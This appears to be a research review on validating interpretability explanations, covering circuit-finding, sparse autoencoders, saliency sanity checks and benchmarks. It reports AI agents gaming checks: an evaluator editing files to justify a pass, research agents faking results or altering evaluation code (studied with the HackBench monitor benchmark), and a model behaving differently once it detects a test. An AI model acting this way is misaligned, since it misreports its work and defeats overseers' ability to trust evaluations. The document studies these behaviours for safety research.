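MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems that human experts identified, and 51 that they missed. Its overall agreement with the experts was above 80%, compared with about 45% for versions that couldn't run the code. However, only one expert checked each project, and that expert was one of the paper's authors. Some disagreements were about how to read the checklist, such as whether repeated code counts as redundant.

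The evaluator also needed supervision because, in early tests, it sometimes edited a project's files to justify a pass, which its instructions prohibited. Bai and colleagues then restricted its access to the files.

Running the code can confirm a circuit's reported fidelity, but a degenerate circuit with an accurately reported fidelity of 95% would pass that check. MechEvalAgent also tests whether findings hold for new inputs and models, which could expose some of these circuits.

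### Remembering or guessing the published answer

Another way to evaluate an agent is to give it a circuit that people have already explained and see whether it reaches the same conclusions. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) did this for six circuit-analysis tasks. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 was given the components of each circuit and had to work out what each one did. It designed its own experiments, averaging 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then judged which published description each of the agent's explanations matched.

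The agent often agreed with the published explanations, but a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and couldn't run experiments did about as well.

Haklay and colleagues then asked Claude about the IOI circuit without giving it any experimental results. Claude listed attention heads in the circuit and described their roles. It had not mentioned recognising the task during the original analysis and had mostly used different terms from the published paper, so the memorisation would have been easy to miss. On a task about which object is in which box, Claude said it didn't know the published circuit but guessed a broadly similar algorithm from one example.

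To test whether Claude was using the evidence, researchers mixed its IOI results with randomly shuffled values. Claude's accuracy changed little at moderate noise but fell sharply when shuffled values made up more than 70% of the mixture, so it was not relying on memory alone. The stable accuracy at moderate noise is ambiguous, because Claude may have recognised the pattern despite the noise or filled in the gaps from memory.

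The published explanations can also be wrong or incomplete. One head in a Pythia model had been labelled as attending to the previous token, but in a sample of 150 texts it attended most to that token only 42% of the time. In the box task, researchers had labelled 40 heads as fetching the correct object, but one of them attended most strongly to that object in only 2% of 500 examples. An agent that described these heads accurately could score lower for disagreeing with the published explanations.

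### Swapping heads that share a function

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that doesn't need a published explanation. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. Each head has one set of weights that determines where it attends (KQ) and another that determines what it copies (OV). They swap each set separately and define the distance between heads h₁ and h₂ as

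$$\text{dist}(h_1,h_2)=\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}}+\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) measures how much a swap changes the model's predicted probabilities. It is zero if the swap leaves them unchanged.

They use these distances to score how an explanation groups the heads. A head's silhouette score is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is its average distance to the other heads in its group and b is its average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. A head with a = 0.1 and b = 0.4 scores 0.75. A negative score means the head is more interchangeable with heads in another group than with those in its own. The table gives the average scores for different groupings.

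| Task | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | System without experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Every method beat random grouping, and the published groups scored best or tied for best. On four of the five tasks, groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to match the published groups more closely. This relationship was almost absent for IOI in Pythia.

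The swap test depends on the model's behaviour, so an agent can't pass it just by sounding like the published paper, although remembering the published groups would still help. It doesn't test the descriptions, so a good grouping would get the same score even if every label were wrong. Two heads with little effect on the output would look interchangeable whatever they did. Haklay and colleagues suggest using the score to choose the most coherent of several runs, but this makes it another target for agents to optimise. The agent's best grouping for acronyms scored 0.30, almost twice as high as the published one, but it wasn't necessarily a better explanation.

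### Finding the hack in the transcript

Researchers can also have a language model monitor an agent's transcript for signs of cheating. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) introduced HackBench to test how well this works, using 169 transcripts of agents doing machine-learning research, each with at least one hack. In 41, the agent cheated without being prompted to. For the other 128, Li and colleagues had a language model insert hacks into real transcripts and update the later output to match.

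The hacks include writing fake result files, training on the test data, and changing the evaluation code to report the best random seed instead of the average. They are hard to find because the median transcript has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one hacked command. The monitor has to identify the exact commands. The table gives the results for four of the eight models tested.

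| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.7 | 72.6 | 64.9 |
| Muse Wonder | 67.9 | 65.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.8 | 68.6 | 53.0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 37.4 | 33.0 | 32.3 |

For a transcript with one hacked command, a monitor that flags that command and one innocent command gets an F1 of 67. The best monitor averaged slightly less than that and missed more than a quarter of the hacked commands in an average transcript.

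HackBench has no honest transcripts, so it doesn't measure how often a monitor would falsely accuse an honest agent. Recall figures for natural hacks may also be too high, because Li and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Sol to find candidates, and any hacks it overlooked are missing from the benchmark. In their preliminary experiments, agents rarely hacked when the instructions explicitly prohibited it, but the agents that recited test answers in Singh and colleagues' experiments had received a similar instruction.

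Even a monitor that caught every hack would miss many degenerate explanations, because an agent can produce them without cheating. Drori's pruning runs used an ordinary search and measured the loss correctly, but many of the resulting pronoun circuits followed the wrong rule. An agent that ran the same search and reported the same loss would leave no hacked command for a monitor to find.

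## How to validate an explanation beyond its scores

To catch degenerate explanations, researchers need to test them in ways the search did not optimise for. They can randomise the model, try the method on a model they already understand, compare it with other methods on a shared benchmark, use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour on new inputs, and check whether the explanation is more useful than something simpler. Randomisation is a sensible first test because it takes little compute, and an explanation that fails may not be worth testing further.

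### Randomise the model

If an explanation describes what a model has learned, destroying what the model learned should change the explanation. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) applied this test to saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier. They replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output back, and compared the maps before and after.

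The simplest saliency method is the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For a model that computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the gradient is (w₁, w₂), so changing the weights changes the explanation. Guided backpropagation modifies this method by setting negative values to zero as the calculation passes back through each ReLU unit. GradCAM uses the gradient at the last convolutional layer, and Guided GradCAM multiplies GradCAM's map by the one from guided backpropagation.

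| Method | Effect of randomising the weights on the map |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Changes |
| GradCAM | Changes |
| Guided backpropagation | Hardly changes |
| Guided GradCAM | Hardly changes |
| Integrated gradients, gradient × input | Looks similar, but positive and negative evidence are scrambled |

Guided backpropagation can't help debug a model, since it produces much the same map for a working network and a broken one. Its maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, which traces outlines without using a network or training data.

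The methods in the last row multiply a gradient by the pixel's own value. In images of handwritten digits, the background has a value of 0, so the product there is 0 whatever the weights are. The map therefore keeps the shape of the digit even when the network is untrained, and a person could easily mistake it for a real explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training data right, although they did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still marked most of each digit as positive evidence. An explanation that doesn't change when the labels are shuffled can't be about the relationship between images and labels.

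A method can also fail a sanity check because of the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed, because its maps highlighted the relevant object for the trained models and looked different for the random model. If an image contains only one object, good and bad maps may both highlight it. Researchers should therefore choose inputs for which the explanations of a trained and an untrained model ought to differ.

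For circuits, the equivalent is to repeat the whole search on a model with randomised weights, as Conmy and colleagues did with shuffled ones. Random edge sets, nonsense tasks and frozen SAE baselines similarly measure how much of a score is achievable without finding anything meaningful. All of these checks can fail to catch an explanation that depends on what the model learned but describes it wrongly. Drori's pronoun circuits that followed the second name would probably pass, because the model may contain that rule as a minor part of its computation.

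### Try the method where the answer is known

Researchers can check a method's answer directly when they already know the model's mechanism. Tracr makes this possible by compiling a short program into the weights of a transformer. ACDC and Edge Pruning both recovered the known mechanisms of two tiny Tracr models. But compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, and they lack anything like GPT-2's backup heads unless the programmer writes them in. Success on Tracr models is therefore weak evidence that a method works on ordinary models, though a method that fails on them is unlikely to work elsewhere.

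InterpBench (2024) tries to make the test more realistic by training transformers to follow a chosen circuit. The training rewards a network when swapping values inside the circuit has the effect expected from the circuit, and discourages other components from affecting the output. Mueller and colleagues trained a model inspired by this approach for the IOI task. They used AUROC to measure how well each method ranked the edges. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen edge in the circuit gets a higher importance score than a randomly chosen edge outside it, so guessing gives about 0.5.

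The table compares these results with the same methods' fidelity on IOI in GPT-2 small. The fidelity score is the area between the fidelity curve and perfect fidelity, so 0 is best. Exact patching replaces one edge at a time and measures the effect, which EAP and EAP-IG estimate. Information flow routes does no ablation. It keeps an edge if one component's output closely resembles the next one's input.

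| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance from the model (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG (activations version) | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| EAP with mean ablation | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching | 0.28 | 0.02 |

Exact patching had the best fidelity on GPT-2 small but ranked the true edges of the known circuit below the false ones. Mueller and colleagues suggest this could be because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow. They also point out that the effect of removing one edge may not reliably predict the effect of removing many. EAP with mean ablation ranked the true edges well but had mediocre fidelity.

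The two columns show that a method with excellent fidelity on one model can fail to find the right edges in another. Because they come from different models, they don't show that exact patching found the wrong circuit in GPT-2 small.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench for sparse autoencoders, using artificial activations with 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions. About 34 features are active at a time. The most common fire up to 40% of the time, and the rarest about one time in 2,000. Two-thirds of the features belong to 128 trees, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if "dog" and "animal" do. Features that share a parent never fire together, and random correlations link features across the whole set.

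One of the designs Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested, matching pursuit, chooses latents one at a time, picking whichever best fits the remaining error. It had the best reconstruction but was poor at recovering the true features. They then varied the number of dimensions, since fewer dimensions make the feature directions overlap more. With more overlap, the other designs reconstructed activations less well. Matching pursuit reconstructed them better but recovered the true features less well, because it was using the overlap to fit activations with the wrong directions. Researchers couldn't have seen this in a real language model, where they have no list of true features to compare with.

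Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap on the same benchmark. A TopK SAE with 20 active latents and a BatchTopK SAE with 100 both explained about 89% to 90% of the variance. The true features had an average similarity of 0.64 to their closest latents in the TopK SAE and 0.49 in the BatchTopK SAE.

Evaluations can disagree even when the true features are known. Matryoshka SAEs ranked first for feature recovery in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments and last in those of Korznikov and colleagues. The two groups used different recovery measures and different numbers of active latents, and only Korznikov and colleagues tested TopK.

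Artificial data also lets researchers test the scores themselves. Chanin built a perfect SAE from the true feature directions, and deliberately bad ones with random weights or a shuffled decoder. A score that can't separate the perfect SAE from the bad ones is unlikely to separate two real SAEs.

The main weakness of all three test beds is that they may not resemble real models. SynthSAEBench assumes that every feature is a straight direction, and nobody knows how many features a real model has or how strongly they correlate. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore present passing it as a minimum requirement. A design that fails when its assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to work on a language model, but one that passes could still fail there.

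### Compare methods on a shared benchmark

Researchers who choose their own task, ablation and metric can often find a combination that favours their method. Mueller and colleagues' MIB benchmark fixes these choices. Its circuit track covers indirect object identification (IOI), arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question across four language models, and includes a hidden test set.

Both of its circuit scores use f(k), the share of the model's logit difference that a circuit recovers when it contains a fraction k of the edges:

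$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(k)\,dk, \qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1 - f(k)|\,dk$$

Suppose a method's circuits had twice the model's logit difference at every size. Its CPR would be 2, higher than the 1 it would get if its circuits matched the model exactly, but its CMD would be 1, as bad as if they recovered nothing. CPR therefore rewards finding the components that favour the right answer, but only CMD measures how closely a circuit reproduces the model, including the components that work against the right answer. Mueller and colleagues consider both goals legitimate.

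*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* gives one version of EAP-IG a CPR of 3.20 on IOI in Gemma-2, which means its circuits' logit difference was on average more than three times the model's own. The same method had a nearly perfect CMD of 0.04. One set of circuits can't have both scores, because a CPR of 3.20 implies a CMD of at least 2.20. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) explain in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* that MIB's code selects the edges with the highest signed importance for CPR and the highest absolute importance for CMD, so a method's two scores come from different circuits.

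CMD also gives very little weight to small circuits, because circuits with up to 1% of the edges occupy only 1% of the range of k. Suppose a method's circuits recovered nothing at any tested size up to 1% of the edges, then matched the model perfectly from 2% upwards. Using MIB's calculation, the method's CMD would be about 0.014, better than the best score of 0.02 on IOI in GPT-2 small. A good CMD is therefore almost no evidence that a circuit with 99% sparsity matches the model.

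A shared benchmark reveals methods that work mainly on the most commonly used example. Exact patching had a circuit-model distance (CMD, where lower is better) of 0.02 on indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small but 0.49 on the same task in Qwen-2.5. One contest entry, which traced whole paths through the network, scored 0.02 in GPT-2 small and 0.57 in Qwen-2.5.

Leaderboards also encourage small gains that may not improve anyone's understanding of the mechanism. Nikankin and colleagues replaced the usual step-by-step choice of edges with an exact optimisation, which found connected circuits with much higher total importance. Fidelity hardly improved, so they suspect that the importance estimates don't match the edges' true importance. When they re-estimated importance on ten resamples of the IOI data, 9.1% of GPT-2 small's edges had a positive score in some samples and a negative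 one in others.

MIB's other track tests mappings from networks to algorithms, and its results can count against a hypothesis as well as for it. For two-digit addition, Mueller and colleagues found that no method located the carried 1 in Gemma-2 better than chance, and the model may have no such variable. A more flexible mapping could still raise the score. In the contest, a non-linear mapping raised the average accuracy for a city's continent in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 83%, but the organisers warn that such mappings can find variables that aren't in the model.

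### Predict new behaviour before looking

MIB's hidden IOI test set uses names and objects absent from the public data, which can expose a circuit tied to particular words. But the new sentences have the same structure as the old ones, so a wrong rule that gave the right answers before will usually do so again. A better test uses inputs on which the claimed mechanism and a plausible alternative would give different answers. Researchers should write down the expected answers before running the model, because a vague account such as "this head handles names" can be made to fit almost any result.

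A correct prediction is good evidence for an explanation only if people would not have made the same prediction without it. Suppose a circuit implies that the model will fail on 80% of some unusual sentences, and someone who has never seen the circuit expects the model to fail on 10%. An observed failure rate near 80% would strongly support the circuit, but it would add almost no support if that person had also expected 80%. A second researcher or a language model can make these baseline predictions without seeing the explanation.

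Researchers should use an explanation to predict how the full model will behave, as Wang and colleagues did successfully for repeated names in IOI. Researchers should also predict the effects of edits, such as what the model will answer after they change one head's output.

This check can catch an explanation that fits the search data by following the wrong rule. The same-gender prompts exposed this problem in Drori's pronoun circuits. The check can miss a rival explanation that nobody thought of, or a backup pathway that operates only when something else fails. Adversarial ablation is better suited to finding backup pathways.

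### Compare with something simpler

Finally, researchers can test the explanation on a practical task against a simpler method. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), cited by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, found that SAEs were worse than logistic-regression probes at detecting concepts. SynthSAEBench reproduces this result. Probes had an average F1 of 0.974 at detecting the 4,096 most common features, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE.

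The probes had labelled examples of each feature and the SAEs didn't, so SAEs could still be useful for finding concepts that nobody has thought to label. But a probe is probably the better choice for someone who already has labels for the concept they're looking for.

Mueller and colleagues compared individual neurons (single numbers in the activation) with SAE latents, using labels for both. They trained a mask to select the neurons or latents that hold a given variable in Gemma-2's activations. The table gives the percentage of swaps with the predicted effect, averaged over layers.

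| What researchers swapped | City's continent | Answer to a multiple-choice question |
|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 75 | 95 |
| Selected neurons | 66 | 84 |
| Selected SAE latents | 64 | 73 |
| Whole activation | 48 | 61 |

The SAEs added nothing here, since selecting from the original numbers worked at least as well. Mueller and colleagues say this agrees with AxBench (2025), where SAEs also did poorly compared with simple methods. AxBench is a benchmark for steering, which means changing a model's activations to change its behaviour.

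The simple alternatives have kept improving. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used individual neurons inside a model's MLPs, which need no extra training. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods did. Anyone proposing a new dictionary of latents should compare it with neurons as well as with probes.

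Checking whether an explanation is useful in practice catches those that score well but have no practical value. It can also reject true explanations, because a correct account of how a model picks "Mary" may have no immediate use, and accept false ones. The printed equations from Singh and colleagues' regression models helped data-analysis agents even when a hidden component made many of the predictions.

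### One circuit claim from headline to verdict

In a hypothetical example, a researcher announces a circuit that chooses between "is" and "are". It keeps 400 of a model's 40,000 edges (99% sparsity) and recovers 94% of the logit difference. The researcher claims that the circuit finds the subject of the sentence and copies whether it is singular or plural.

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Same search on ten randomised models | Recovers at most 15% of the trained model's logit difference |
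| Same search on a model with a known circuit of 50 edges | Returns 60 edges, of which 42 are correct |
| Shared benchmark | CMD of 0.05, compared with 0.75 for random edges |
| 200 new sentences, with predictions made in advance | The full model is right on 180 and the circuit on 50 |
| Flagging sentences the model will get wrong, with 5% false alarms | Catches 30 of 100 errors, compared with 55 for a linear probe |

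The randomised models show that the search depended on something the trained model had learned. On the known circuit, 30% of the returned edges were wrong and the search missed 16% of the right ones. If the 30% error rate held for the new circuit, about 120 of its 400 edges would be irrelevant. The benchmark score suggests that the search generally works, but it is weak evidence about circuits with only 1% of the edges. So far the claim looks reasonable, with some doubt about individual edges.

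The results on the new sentences refute the explanation. In the sentences used for the search, such as "The keys on the table are", the subject was always the first noun. The researcher then tried sentences such as "Behind the cabinets, the key is", where the first noun and the subject need different verb forms. The circuit was right only 25% of the time, while guessing would give 50%, so it was mostly following the first noun. Even if the full model was also right on every sentence the circuit got right, the two agreed on at most 70 of the 200 sentences.

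The poor result at flagging errors would not have refuted the claim by itself, because a probe can outperform even a true explanation at this task. But it removes the argument that the circuit is useful even if it is wrong.

The researcher can still claim, more narrowly, that 400 edges are enough to reproduce most of the model's preference when the subject comes first. These edges may belong to a first-noun shortcut that the model uses alongside a better rule. The researcher could test this by removing them from the full model, which should then get worse mainly on sentences where the shortcut works.

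### Mechanism or usefulness

Researchers disagree about whether testing should aim for a true account of the mechanism or a tool that works. Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved towards usefulness. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe a shift from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. They measure progress on proxy tasks, which can be tested on current models and stand in for the real goal. They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with prompting, steering, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new methods only when these have failed.

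In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Nanda called himself a convert to probes, "a really simple, really boring technique". His interviewer, Wiblin, reports that Nanda thinks interpretability's most ambitious vision is probably dead.

Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on fully understanding the mechanisms of neural networks, but now gives more weight to research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people can learn less from reading their output. Another is that AI systems have carried out real cyberattacks and tried to cover up prohibited actions, and investigators need to find out why.

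Even an exhaustive search can leave many explanations with perfect scores, so the alternatives to judging an explanation by its usefulness are weak. If researchers test an explanation on a practical task, they can check the result without first agreeing on the true mechanism.

Partial understanding of a model can also be enough, without a full circuit. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda cites Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. The model showed no misaligned behaviour in a safety evaluation, but it could often detect that it was being tested. When researchers suppressed its internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time, which showed that the original result was too optimistic.

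Those who defend mechanistic explanations reply that a useful tool can mislead people once conditions change. Suppose a probe catches 95% of a model's lies in tests where the lies are always evasively worded. It may have learned to detect evasive wording, in which case it will miss a lie that is worded directly. Knowing what the probe responds to would reveal this problem even when more test data of the same kind wouldn't.

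Practical tasks can be gamed too. Developers use "unlearning" to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, and can judge whether it worked by checking if the model still answers questions about that knowledge correctly. Shone and Dunlap tested unlearning methods on cybersecurity knowledge. The models did well on the practical test, but evidence from inside them suggested that most of the methods had hidden the knowledge instead of removing it.

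*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the pragmatic approach to choosing research keeps whatever beats a simple baseline, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* adds that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would be used. This is a good argument for funding some research without a planned application, but it doesn't help anyone tell a true explanation from a degenerate one. The pragmatic programme's answer to gaming is for researchers to keep trying to break their own proxy tasks. This is sensible, but they may not notice when a task stops tracking the real goal.

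The two aims overlap most in the investigations Lindsey describes. If a model hides a prohibited action, developers need to know the actual cause, because a convincing but false explanation would lead them to fix the wrong thing. They need an accurate account of that one decision but don't need a complete account of the model.

Tools that translate a model's activations into text could help. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors on them, although Lindsey says they aren't reliable enough to be a primary defence. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that the network writing the text can invent thoughts the model never had. Such a monitor could flag misbehaviour accurately and still give the wrong reason for it, so researchers need to validate its alarms and its explanations separately.
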